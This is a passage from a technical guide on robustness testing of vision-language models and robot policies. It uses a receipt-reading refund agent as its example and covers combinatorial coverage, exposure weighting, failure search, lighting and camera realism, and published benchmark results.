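A single test with k factors contains "k choose t" t-way combinations (*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, 2023). With six dimensions, each slice contains 15 pairs, so covering all 93 pairs takes at least seven slices. Lighting and rotation raise that minimum to nine, because they have nine combinations and each slice shows only one of them. The following nine slices cover all 93 pairs.

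| Slice | Lighting | Rotation | Receipt type | Sharpness | Text height | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dim | Up to 5° | Staffed till | Soft | Small | Present |
| 2 | Dim | Over 5° to 15° | Self-checkout | Sharp | Small | Absent |
| 3 | Dim | Over 15° to 30° | Online order | Sharp | Large | Present |
| 4 | Indoor | Up to 5° | Self-checkout | Sharp | Large | Present |
| 5 | Indoor | Over 5° to 15° | Online order | Soft | Small | Absent |
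| 6 | Indoor | Over 15° to 30° | Staffed till | Sharp | Small | Absent |
| 7 | Daylight | Up to 5° | Online order | Sharp | Small | Absent |
| 8 | Daylight | Over 5° to 15° | Staffed till | Sharp | Large | Present |
| 9 | Daylight | Over 15° to 30° | Self-checkout | Soft | Large | Absent |

The ten slices of the one-at-a-time plan contain only 60 of the 93 pairs, so pairwise testing covers more pairs with less work. However, failures in pairwise testing are harder to diagnose. If the agent fails on slice 1, the cause could be the dim light, the soft focus, the small print, the extra text or some combination of them.

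Pairwise coverage also misses failures that need three conditions at once. No slice in the table is dim, soft and rotated by more than 15°, although each pair of those values appears somewhere. The agent's dimensions have 305 three-way combinations. Nine slices can cover at most 180 of them, and covering them all would take at least 27. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) describes two-way coverage as insufficient for mission-critical software, and cites the US standards institute NIST for the claim that interactions of at most four to six parameters trigger all failures. That claim comes from conventional software, where a particular combination of settings reaches a faulty line of code. Because a model has no such line and its accuracy may fall a little with each added difficulty, there is less reason to expect a limit on how many conditions a failure can require.

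Testing pairs of conditions can still help predict the results of larger combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) used three perturbations with six severity levels each, giving 216 combinations. It tested the 91 combinations with at most two active perturbations, then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the results of the other 125.

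They start by checking whether the perturbations have independent effects. If a classifier keeps 90% accuracy under one perturbation, 80% under another and 70% under a third, independent effects would leave 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. A tester can compare the products for pairs of perturbations with measured results. If they agree, multiplication may be good enough for triples. If they don't, the random forest can learn from the discrepancies.

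The team tested this method on five tasks, including traffic signs, road scenes and pairs of written questions. Over 90% of the estimates fell within ten percentage points of the true accuracy, although this figure includes combinations used for training. In the hardest region, where all three perturbations were at moderate or high severity, the largest error in average accuracy was 10.9 points. The method needed at least 58% fewer model runs than a full test.

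A similar plan for the refund agent would test 43 slices: the baseline, nine with one change and 33 with two. The retailer would predict the results for the other 173. An error of ten points is too large to distinguish 97% accuracy from 90%, but small enough to show which slices are worth testing. Arif and colleagues also warn that the predictions can fail when three conditions interact in a way that no pair reveals, and recommend using a small part of the budget to test triples if a tester suspects this. Their systems were classifiers and an object detector, so the error may be different for an agent that reads a receipt and then decides what to do.

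### Sampling by exposure

A pairwise plan gives each lighting band three of the nine slices, even if customers rarely photograph receipts in daylight. Its average result is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy in use. Wiesbrock makes this objection to combinatorial testing in general. In his cats-and-dogs example, a combinatorial selection includes roughly equal numbers of long-snouted and short-snouted cats, regardless of how common each type is among real cats.

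Testers can instead select conditions in proportion to their exposure. The retailer could draw a random sample from the photographs that customers have already sent and keep those inside the domain. Before launch it has no such photographs, so it would need a model of the exposures. Wiesbrock builds one for automatic trains by attaching a probability to every slice. Engineers specify how often each value occurs on its own and describe the main dependencies as functions, and an algorithm calculates the rest, because estimating thousands of probabilities one by one would be impractical.

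Dependencies between conditions can greatly change how often they occur together. Suppose 20% of receipt photographs are dim and 30% are blurry. If these conditions were independent, 6% of photographs would be both. But dim light tends to cause blur, and if half of the dim photographs are blurry, the share rises to 10%.

A tester doesn't have to collect photographs in these proportions, because weighting can correct the result afterwards. If slice s has exposure p(s) and measured error rate e(s), the error rate in use is

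e = Σ p(s) × e(s),

where Σ means a sum over all slices. Take a simple case in which one slice accounts for 90% of photographs and has an error rate of 2%, while another accounts for 10% and has an error rate of 20%. Equal numbers of tests give an average of 11%. The weighted figure is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. The retailer can thus test a difficult slice heavily and still report a representative number.

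The correction works only if the test photographs within each slice resemble those that customers send. If most errors in the dim band occur below 70 lux, a tester who takes every photograph at 180 lux will underestimate the band's error rate, and weighting cannot correct this. Wiesbrock would keep dividing slices until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each one. He concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends the finest division they can manage.

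Sampling by exposure is the right way to estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use, but it is poor at finding rare failures. A random sample of 1,000 photographs has about a 37% chance of including none from a slice with an exposure of 0.001. The method also assumes that conditions arise by chance. A fraudster who discovers that the agent approves dim photographs with handwriting over the date will send more of them, so past frequencies will no longer apply.

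### Searching for failures

A search uses the results so far to decide what to test next. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a large language model to make this decision. A person first lists the categories of conditions and the possible values of each. The language model picks one value from each category, a tool turns the resulting description into an image, and the system under test passes or fails on that image.

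After each test, the software updates a Gaussian process for every category. This is a statistical model that predicts results for untested values from similar tested ones and also estimates its own uncertainty. In a fixed share of steps, the algorithm overrides the language model and chooses the description w with the highest value of

f(w) × p(w),

where f(w) is the predicted tendency to fail and p(w) is how likely the conditions are in operation. Of two descriptions with the same predicted failure, it tests the more common one. (The paper's discussion also describes the override as choosing the most uncertain input, which is a different rule.)

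The first experiment used handwritten digits in 100 combinations of ten digits and ten colours. The team created known weaknesses in a classifier by removing every 7, every cyan digit, or ten random digit-colour pairs from its training data. The search found failures much faster when they shared a digit or a colour than when they were scattered at random. This is to be expected, since learning from earlier failures helps a search only if later failures resemble them.

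The second experiment tested AirTrack, which looks for other aircraft in camera images. Time of day, cloud, background, season and weather gave 1,440 combinations, and an image model produced the scenes from real templates. The language model found many more failures with the override than without it, and found them faster than when the override chose inputs at random. Giving the language model direct access to the uncertainty estimates worked worse, partly because the model sometimes repeated tests.

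Some of the 1,440 combinations make little physical sense, such as a thunderstorm under a clear sky. A failure in a generated scene may also come from a quirk of the image generator, so a tester should try to reproduce it with real images. This is easier for the retailer, which can print a receipt and photograph it under the conditions that seemed to cause the failure.

A search cannot produce an accuracy figure. If it finds 30 failures in 100 tests, the agent doesn't necessarily fail 30% of the time, because the search favored conditions where failures seemed likely. Finding no failures is also hard to interpret unless the tester knows how much of the domain the search covered.

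### SliceScorer's formula

Aich and colleagues automate a narrower decision: which slice should a tester try next, given results for some slices and none for the rest? Their SliceScorer is a fixed formula, so the same results always produce the same ranking and a reviewer can see why a slice came first. The set of all slices is the Cartesian product

S = V₁ × V₂ × … × V_d,

where V_j is the list of values for dimension j, and d is the number of dimensions. SliceScorer ranks the slices that have no test examples.

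It begins by estimating how common each slice is. The paper calls this "exposure", but it measures frequency in the existing test data, which may differ a lot from frequency in use. For a value v of dimension j,

P_j(v) = (n_j(v) + α) / (N + α|V_j|),

where n_j(v) is the number of test examples with that value, N is the total number of examples, |V_j| is the number of possible values, and α is a smoothing constant, set to 1. Smoothing prevents a single unseen value from making the whole estimate zero. If the retailer had 100 photographs and none in dim light, the estimate for dim light would be 1/103, or about 0.01.

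SliceScorer then multiplies the estimates for the slice's values s₁ to s_d, as if the dimensions were independent, and converts the result into a rarity weight:

E(s) = (P₁(s₁) × … × P_d(s_d))^τ

w_rare(s) = (1 − E(s))^γ

The exponent τ compresses the differences between exposures, and γ controls how strongly the formula favours rare slices. The experiments used τ = 0.6 and γ = 2.

The other part of the score comes from failures in similar slices. A text encoder turns the labels of each slice into a list of numbers, and SliceScorer finds up to five tested slices with a similarity of at least 0.3. It multiplies the similarity of each neighbour s′ by that neighbour's error rate ε(s′), takes the largest product and caps it at 0.8:

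ε̂(s) = min(max[sim(s, s′) × ε(s′)], 0.8)

w_nb(s) = 1 + ε̂(s)

φ(s) = w_rare(s) × w_nb(s)

If a slice has no sufficiently similar neighbour, ε̂(s) is zero. The final score is φ(s), and the highest score comes first.

Consider two untested slices for the refund agent, with both exponents set to 1 for simplicity. Slice A has an exposure of 0.01 and a tested neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 and an error rate of 0.4. Slice B has an exposure of 0.001 and no neighbour.

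- Slice A scores (1 − 0.01) × (1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.99 × 1.36 ≈ 1.35.
- Slice B scores (1 − 0.001) × 1 = 0.999 ≈ 1.00.

Slice B is ten times rarer, yet its rarity weight is less than 1% higher, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the neighbour's failures. The published exponents give rarity more influence, changing the rarity weights to 0.88 and 0.97 and the scores to 1.19 and 0.97. But with thousands of slices, most exposures are tiny. If all values were equally common, each of the 3,840 driving slices would have a rarity weight of about 0.986, and even an infinitely rare slice could score only 1.4% more, while the neighbour term can add up to 80%.

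The similarity measure is also weak because it compares the wording of the labels, which does not always show which conditions cause similar errors. For example, "soft focus" and "small print" are dissimilar phrases, but both conditions remove the fine strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

Raising the score for rarity is also doubtful, because risk depends partly on how often a failure happens. If exposure is treated as frequency in use and the neighbour estimate as the failure rate, slice A would produce 3.6 failures per 1,000 photographs, while slice B could produce at most one, even if the agent failed every time. A risk measure weighted by frequency therefore favours common slices, as AutoODD's formula does, whereas SliceScorer gives them lower scores.

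The rarity term would make most sense if rare conditions had been tested less or were more dangerous. But none of the slices in the ranking has been tested, and the formula has no term for severity. A driving developer could reasonably prioritise a rare slice in which a mistake might kill someone, but would do better to state that severity explicitly. The refund agent can lose at most £25 on any one receipt, so the retailer has little reason to favour rare photographs.

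### How well SliceScorer ranked driving scenes

Aich and colleagues tested the formula on three driving VLMs: WiseAD, DriveMM and Cosmos-Reason2-2B. They estimated the true error rate of each slice from a separate reference set of about 329,000 examples. Their main measure, regret, compares the average error rate of the first k recommended slices with that of the best possible k slices, and a perfect score is zero.

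The main comparison was with SliceFinder, which finds groups of existing test examples on which a model does badly. It doesn't rank untested slices, so the team built a simplified version that adds up how much worse than average the model performs for each individual value.

| Model | Method | Regret, k = 500 | Regret, k = 1,000 | Regret, k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiseAD | SliceScorer | 0.562 | 0.385 | 0.026 |
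| WiseAD | SliceFinder, adapted | 0.510 | 0.346 | 0.076 |
| DriveMM | SliceScorer | 0.349 | 0.211 | 0.013 |
| DriveMM | SliceFinder, adapted | 0.319 | 0.181 | 0.037 |
| Cosmos | SliceScorer | 0.485 | 0.311 | 0.015 |
| Cosmos | SliceFinder, adapted | 0.442 | 0.245 | 0.053 |

The paper's main result is that SliceScorer reduced regret by 65% on DriveMM and 71% on Cosmos. Both figures are for a list of 5,000 slices, but the domain contains only 3,840, so a tester who can run that many doesn't need a ranking. At 500 and 1,000 slices, where the order matters, SliceScorer had higher regret than SliceFinder on all three models.

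Even SliceScorer's advantage at 5,000 slices may come from the length of the lists. SliceFinder's diversity score is identical at 1,000 and 5,000 slices for each model, which suggests that its list ended at 1,000. SliceLine, another adapted method, came close to SliceScorer at 5,000, with a regret of 0.0136 against 0.0130 on DriveMM.

Aich and colleagues argue that SliceScorer is meant to provide variety as well as find failures. Its first 500 recommendations were more varied than SliceFinder's on every model. That helps a tester who wants broad coverage, but pairwise testing provides variety more directly and guarantees that every pair is included.

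The team also tested the rarity and neighbour terms separately. With the rarity term alone, regret at 500 slices was 0.627 on WiseAD and 0.516 on Cosmos. With the neighbour term alone, it was 0.558 and 0.486, almost the same as with the full formula. The rarity term therefore seems to have done very little to help find failures, as expected from the arithmetic above.

For conditions outside the domain, SliceScorer barely beat random selection. On WiseAD, its regret at 5,000 slices was 0.353, compared with 0.356 for a random list. The reference set could cover at most 0.4% of the 91 million slices, so this experiment could hardly have shown whether the recommendations were good.

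The reference data have problems too. A vision-language model labelled the weather, road and traffic in each scene, and another model wrote questions and answers for datasets that had none. A third judged the driving models' answers against the reference text, without access to the image. If the labelling model labels wet roads at night as dry, the driving models' errors there are counted in the wrong slices, and the "true" ranking is wrong.

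Four experts checked the labels on 100 examples. They agreed in 83% of comparisons, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement, which happens when most answers fall into one category. Kappa can be low in that situation even when raters usually agree. Still, the check provides only weak evidence that experts could reliably tell good labels from bad ones, and agreement would not by itself make a label correct.

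SliceNav, the larger system around SliceScorer, lets a developer ask in ordinary language which conditions need testing. A language model interprets the request and decides whether to rank slices, add new values, fetch images or run an evaluation. SliceScorer still does the ranking. The lists that SliceNav returned over ten repetitions of 15 requests had an average overlap of 0.957, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.027 for a language model that wrote its own lists from a summary of the data. Consistency makes a test plan easier to audit, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is good.

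Whatever method a tester uses to select combinations, the images obtained may not cover them all. In one SliceNav run, a developer asked for missing slices with foggy highways. The system found 225, but the images it then retrieved covered only two distinct slices. A tester therefore has to check which conditions appear in the images, not just count the slices requested.

### A test plan for the refund agent

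The retailer can combine these methods, since each serves a different purpose with few tests. It could begin with the baseline and the nine pairwise slices. If the agent fails on slice 1, which differs from the baseline in four dimensions, the retailer can test four more slices, each returning one of those dimensions to its baseline value. If the agent does better under normal lighting, for instance, that suggests lighting is at least part of the cause.

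The retailer can next test a few triples that it has reason to worry about. For example, dim light, soft focus and small print all remove fine detail, so they should be tested together. The retailer can then test combinations similar to any that failed, starting with the conditions most common in customers' images.

The accuracy figure should come from a separate random sample of customers' photographs, or from slices weighted by their exposure. That sample should not include photographs that the search selected because the model seemed likely to fail on them. If the supplier releases a new version of the model, the retailer can repeat the ten fixed slices to compare the two versions directly, but it should also run a new search, because the new version may fail under different conditions.

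## Testing under changed lighting, rotation and camera angle

To test a slice such as "dim light, rotated by 15° to 30°", the tester needs images that match it. The tester can edit existing images, change the lights and cameras in a simulated scene, or photograph real objects under measured conditions. Editing takes by far the least effort, but it can produce images that no real camera would produce.

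### Editing, simulation and photography

A script can darken or rotate 10,000 receipt photographs in minutes. Testers can compare each edited image with its original, so if the agent consistently does worse on the edited versions, the edit is the cause. But software can only alter what the original photograph recorded. It cannot reveal text hidden behind a thumb, and a darkened image keeps the shadows cast by the original lamp.

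A simulator calculates each image from a three-dimensional model of the scene, so shadows and reflections move correctly when the tester moves a lamp. A simulated robot can also act on what it sees, which still photographs don't allow. Simulation takes far more computing, however. In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested robot models in 78,604 simulated runs, which took more than 580 hours on graphics processors. Someone also has to build the scenes, and the results apply to a real machine only to the extent that the simulator imitates the real camera and materials. Simulation makes little sense for receipts because the retailer would need convincing models of creased thermal paper and of each phone's image processing.

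Real photographs include all of this automatically, but they take time to collect. If the retailer photographs 60 receipts at four light levels with two phones, it gets 480 images, which takes about eight hours at one a minute. It should use the same 60 receipts throughout, because otherwise a difference in results between light levels could arise because some receipts are harder to read than others.

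The retailer could use edited images to find out which conditions matter and real photographs to set the limits. It should compare the two methods on the same receipts. If the agent misreads 3% of artificially darkened receipts but 9% of the same receipts photographed in dim light, the edited images are too easy and cannot be used to set a limit.

### Why darkening an image does not reproduce dim light

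Suppose a tester takes a photograph at 500 lux and multiplies every pixel by 0.4 to imitate 200 lux. The result is too dark, because ordinary image files do not store light in proportion. A pixel value x between 0 and 1 stands for roughly x^2.2 units of light. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, a test of vision-language models in dark rooms, therefore convert to light, reduce it and convert back:

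x′ = (2^(−ΔEV) × x^2.2)^(1/2.2)

Here ΔEV is the number of times the light halves. With 40% of the light and unchanged camera settings, a white paper pixel with a value of 200 (out of 255) becomes 200 × 0.4^(1/2.2) ≈ 132. The tester instead multiplied the pixel value by 0.4 and got 80, which corresponds to 0.4^2.2 ≈ 13% of the light, or about 67 lux.

Even the correct conversion leaves out noise. Light arrives as photons, and if a pixel receives N photons on average, the count varies by about √N. For example, a pixel might receive 1,000 photons from white paper or 800 from faded ink.

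| Image | Difference between paper and ink | Noise on the paper | Difference ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright photograph | 200 | 32 | 6.3 |
| Same photograph, light scaled to 40% by software | 80 | 13 | 6.3 |
| Photograph taken with 40% of the light | 80 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Photograph taken with 1% of the light | 2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Darkening a photograph in software reduces the noise along with the contrast, so the ink stands out as well as before. In real dim light, the contrast falls faster than the noise, until the ink cannot be distinguished from the noise. Phones compensate for dim light, so the real photograph may look brighter than the edited one and still be harder to read.

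Clipping also destroys information, because a sensor records everything above its maximum as the same white. If a phone exposes for a dark room and a lamp reflects off the receipt, both paper and ink inside the reflection can reach 255. Multiplying the pixel values by 0.4 turns both into 102, which doesn't recover the digits. Rounding has a similar effect in dark images. The darkest level in DarkQA halves the light nine times, which turns paper at 200 and faded ink at 180 into 12 and 11, reducing 20 steps of contrast to one.

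Park and colleagues simulate sensor noise by estimating the sensor's original readings, adding four kinds of noise and processing the result into an ordinary image. They also make a noise-free version of every dark image to separate the effect of darkness from that of noise. The benchmark has about 9,400 questions on objects and rooms in 52 indoor scenes. Every model they tested did worse as the images got darker. Software that brightens dark images helped at some levels of darkness but did not restore the accuracy the models had in good light.

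*Allegory of the Cave* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what a finished photograph loses compared with raw data, the sensor measurements that a camera turns into a picture. In two scenes with illuminated text, the researchers brightened and clipped the raw data, saved it as an ordinary image, and then reversed these steps. Clipping affected 5.79% and 3.20% of the pixels. The brightest areas originally had values of 0.96 and 0.98 but were recovered as only 0.20, and the loss fell mainly on the text the model needed to read.

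They then trained some versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on raw data and others on ordinary images, with the same questions. The test set had 2,183 examples, with an emphasis on low light and strong contrast, and a language model graded the answers. The largest model scored 82.66% with raw data and 78.84% with ordinary images, and the two smaller sizes showed similar gaps. The models with raw data also received the camera's settings, which added about half a point in a separate test of the smallest model. The remaining gap of about three points suggests that ordinary images lose information a model could have used. This gap is an average over many kinds of questions, from colours to shop signs, so it doesn't estimate the loss for receipts.

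The retailer's agent will still receive finished photographs, but its testers could save raw files from their own phones and apply the darkening and noise before those files are processed into finished photographs.

### Turning the image, the receipt or the camera

"Rotated by 20°" can describe different changes. When software rotates a photo of a receipt, the table and shadows turn with the receipt. The software also has to fill the empty corners and recalculate the pixels, which slightly blurs small print. When a person turns the receipt on the table, the lamp stays where it was, so glare may fall across different lines of text. If the camera is directly overhead and the light is even, the two methods give nearly the same picture of the receipt, and the software edit is good enough.

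Unlike changing the lighting or rotating the image, tilting the camera changes the shape of the text. Suppose a phone is 30 cm from the middle of a receipt 20 cm long and views it at 45° instead of from directly above. Measured along the camera's line of sight, the near end is about 23 cm away and the far end 37 cm, so print at the near end looks 1.6 times as wide. The angle also makes characters shorter relative to their width. Digits that would be 20 pixels tall from above are about 24 pixels tall at the near end and 9 at the far end.

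The refund agent's domain limits the angle of the printed lines and the height of the total, but it doesn't limit camera tilt. A customer usually photographs the receipt from the bottom end, where the total is, so the total could pass the 12-pixel check while the date at the top is too small to read. The retailer could measure the text height of every field the agent needs, or estimate the tilt from how much narrower the receipt looks at one end.

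Software can exactly reproduce the geometry of a tilted view of a flat receipt by warping the image. It cannot do this for a crumpled receipt or a room full of objects, because moving the camera reveals some surfaces and hides others. Testers need a simulator or a real camera for those cases.

### When the correct answer should change

Let A(x) be the correct answer to a question about image x, and let T be a change to that image. T preserves the answer if

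A(T(x)) = A(x).

Dimming, rotating or tilting a photograph of a receipt does not change the printed total, so the tester can reuse the original label. The same change can alter the answer to another question. Turning the picture by 180° puts a different item on its left but does not change what is on the left of the receipt, so a question about the left has to specify which is meant. Rotation can also make a cropped number ambiguous. A crop that shows only "89" looks like "68" upside down, whereas the rest of the receipt would show which way up it is.

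Moving the camera can change the correct answer to a question even when changing the lighting would not. For example, some DarkQA questions ask which object is closest. The answer is the same in the dark but may differ from another corner of the room. If an agent returns a position, such as a point to click, the tester also has to apply any rotation or scaling of the image to the expected coordinates.

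The correct action can also change when the correct reading stays the same. For example, if the agent may approve no more than £10 from a dim photograph, it should still read a £15 receipt as £15 but pass it to a clerk.

If a tester uses only changes that preserve the correct answer, a model that ignores the changed input can look robust. In *LIBERO-Plus*, a simulation study of vision-language-action models controlling a robot arm, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the instructions did relatively little harm. When they removed the instructions altogether, one model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on one group of tasks. Success fell almost to zero when they named a different object in the same scene, because the models largely ignored the instructions and kept reaching for the original object.

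The refund agent could have a similar fault. If it took the amount from the customer's message instead of the photograph, it would pass every lighting test. To catch this, the retailer should reprint some receipts with a different total and check that the agent's answer changes.

### Checking that people can still do the task

If nobody can read a darkened receipt, an agent's failure to read it shows little about its robustness. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, checked their tests for this problem. They had used an automated search to find small changes to images and prompts that made four VLMs fail to draw boxes around named objects. They then paid online workers to do the same task on 144 of the changed inputs, with the option to reject an input if the image or prompt was unclear. The workers made 2,976 assessments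 for about €124.

The workers accepted between 60.2% and 75.9% of the inputs, depending on which model the search had targeted. The study scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The workers averaged between 0.467 and 0.540 on the inputs they accepted, while the four models averaged between 0.012 and 0.243. The workers still outscored the models when every rejection counted as zero.

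The comparison favours people because the search looked for inputs on which the models failed. The human scores are also modest, given that a model had to score at least 0.5 on an unchanged image before the search would use it. The workers saw only changed inputs, so the study cannot separate the effect of the changes from that of careless drawing.

The workers also often disagreed about which inputs were usable. The agreement score was 0.2, which means two workers made the same choice about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One person's rejection is therefore weak evidence that an image is unusable. The image changes included blur, fog and altered contrast but not rotation or dimming, so a tester can reuse the method but not the acceptance rates.

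The check is easier for receipts, because a typed total is either right or wrong. The retailer could show each changed photograph to three people who haven't seen the original and ask them to type the shop, date and total, or mark it unreadable. Including a few unchanged photographs would show how often people mistype. If at least two people read everything correctly, the agent should be able to as well. Otherwise, the image is still a useful test, but the agent should ask for a new photograph rather than return a confident guess.

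### VLATest and LIBERO-Plus

VLATest was an early large test of how lighting and camera position affect VLAs. Seven models had to pick up objects, move them, stack them or put them inside something. Wang and colleagues ran each model on 4,000 scenes under normal conditions, then reran the 1,434 successes three times with each kind of change. They multiplied the light by a random factor between 1/20 and 20. In separate runs, they moved the camera by up to 5 cm and rotated it by up to 5° around each axis. They checked the most extreme images themselves and judged the scenes still recognisable.

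The models repeated 61.3% of their successes after a lighting change but only 34.0% after a camera change. Brighter light did more harm than dimmer light. The models repeated about 40% of their successes when the light was above eight times its normal level, compared with 60% at 0.15 times.

These models were poor even in normal conditions, and the best one picked up the right object in only 34.4% of scenes. The average for changed lighting also obscures a difference between tasks. Successes at picking up objects fell from 895 to 404, but successes at moving one object near another fell only from 423 to 403, and three models repeated all their successes at the moving task. This difference is large enough to justify checking whether the lighting really changed in both tasks.

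LIBERO-Plus began with better models. It uses LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, on which the ten models Fei and colleagues tested succeeded between 76.5% and 97.6% of the time. It also divides lighting and camera changes more finely:

| Setting | What changes |
|---|---|
| Light colour | The colour that surfaces reflect evenly, such as pure red |
| Light direction | The direction of a parallel light source |
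| Highlights | The strength of bright reflections, as on metal |
| Shadows | On or off |
| Camera distance | 1.01 to 2 times the original |
| Camera position | Movement around the scene, within cones of 15° to 75° |
| Camera orientation | A turn of 2° to 10° with the camera in place |

The other changes affected the background, the robot's starting pose, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction and the quality of the image (blur and fog). The table gives success rates in per cent and omits image quality.

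| Model | No change | Light | Camera | Background | Starting pose | Layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 92.4 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 16.8 | 92.5 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks together | 97.6 | 91.6 | 57.9 | 83.6 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
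| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 15.8 | 78.5 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 31.0 | 4.0 | 50.5 | 41.1 | 63.9 | 67.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 30.2 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 4.3 | 80.0 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 58.3 | 90.4 | 36.7 | 76.5 | 80.1 |

The ten models' average success rate fell from 90.6% to 61.0% when the lighting changed and to 28.5% when the camera changed. Camera changes hurt performance more than lighting changes in both studies, even though LIBERO-Plus tested far more capable models.

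Fei and colleagues attribute much of the models' resistance to lighting changes to a second camera on the robot's wrist, which captures objects from close up. The two otherwise similar versions of OpenVLA-OFT support this, losing 11.3 points under changed lighting with the wrist camera and 27.1 without it. When they replaced the main camera's picture with a black frame, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. Fei and colleagues also write that models without a wrist camera often lost more than 60 points under changed lighting, but in their table only OpenVLA did.

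The paper's description of the changes as "modest" does not fit all the camera settings, since doubling the distance or moving the camera by tens of degrees gives a very different view. The table also combines all three camera settings into one figure, so a developer cannot tell whether a small twist or a large move caused the failures.

The study tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT as well, with 2,000 trials for each. Its measure of interaction looks complicated, but it is negative exactly when

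s₁₁ × s₀₀ < s₁₀ × s₀₁,

where s₀₀ is the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ is the rate with both. Pairs therefore do worse than they would if each change had an independent effect. The result was consistently negative, whereas Mallak and Maalouf's driving models did better than expected on some combinations.

### Newer robot models

Overall scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. On the final benchmark, which leaves out the easiest tasks, π0 succeeded 53.6% of the time. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites 85.7% for π0's successor, π0.5, and 83.9% for another recent model, VLANeXt. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports consistently good results under changed lighting for a model trained only on the standard LIBERO tasks.

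Camera changes remain difficult. Six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) scored 58.26% on average when the camera changed, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored lowest at 40.22%. The models' ranking on unchanged tasks did not reliably predict their ranking after changes.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate camera effects most clearly in *LIBERO-RIG*, where they changed only the robot's hardware and setup. They turned the main camera in place by 2° to 25°, moved it around the scene by 5° to 50° while keeping it aimed at the tabletop, or changed its lens. They also twisted and shifted the wrist camera. Each kind of change had five levels, and the table shows the average success rate (%) across those levels for five of the nine models.

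| Model | No change | Camera turned | Camera moved | Different lens | Wrist camera shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 86.7 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 67.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 87.4 | 73.0 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 32.9 | 29.5 | 65.8 | 82.3 |
| NORA | 83.8 | 24.9 | 11.6 | 33.4 | 84.0 |

Moving the camera hurt the performance of all nine models more than turning it did. This is partly due to the chosen ranges, since the moves covered up to 50° and also increased the distance, while the turns stopped at 25°. π0.5 did worse after a shift of the wrist camera than after any other change in the study. A wrist camera can protect a robot against bad lighting, but the operational design domain then also has to cover shifts of that camera.

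Cui and colleagues replaced the human check with one that suits robots. For every condition, they confirmed that at least one evaluated model, or a controller that knew exactly what had changed, could complete the task. They also checked that the goal was still visible after camera changes. Passing these checks shows that a task is possible, but the controller may succeed where the pictures alone would not give enough information.

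Training on varied views helps, but the size of the gain depends on the test. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with changed conditions and raised its success rate under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training views differed from the test views by only 5°. In LIBERO-RIG, the retrained model reached 78.7% when the camera moved, compared with 59.0% for the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT. The gain did not extend to faults that leave the picture unchanged, such as a miscalibrated arm.

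Another approach is to design the model for different camera setups. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), camera positions absent from training reduced π0.5's success rate by 16.00 percentage points, but reduced that of a model with configurable cameras by only 0.81 points.

These camera results probably overstate the risk for the refund agent, because a robot arm has to work out where objects are in space, while the agent only has to read text. The agent's more likely problem is that text at the far end of a tilted receipt becomes hard to read.

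How a camera processes light may matter more when the photographs come from many phones. *RawVLA* (2026) changed only the tonal contrast of the robot's images. At one setting, Qwen3-OFT's success rate fell from 97.75% to 15.50%, while Qwen3-PI's went from 97.65% to 96.50%. Phones also render contrast differently, and a software update can change how a phone does it, so the retailer should photograph its test receipts with several makes of phone and repeat part of the test after a major camera update.

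## Testing under blur, noise and low resolution

A well-lit, upright photograph can still be unreadable if the phone moved, an app compressed the file too much or software shrank the image before the model received it. Testers can add most of these faults to existing photographs, but they need to compare the edited images with photographs in which the faults occurred naturally.

### Setting the strength of each fault

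| Perturbation | What happens to the image | What sets its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, which approximates poor focus | Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours | The spread of the weights, σ, in pixels |
| Motion blur | Each point smears into a line | Length of the line in pixels, and its direction |
| Sensor noise | Pixel values vary at random | Standard deviation of the variation, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
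| Compression | The file loses fine detail, in JPEG within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels | Quality setting (lower is stronger) |
| Occlusion | Something covers part of the image | Share of the image covered, and which part |
| Loss of resolution | Fewer pixels show the same scene | Scaling factor, or the resulting letter height |

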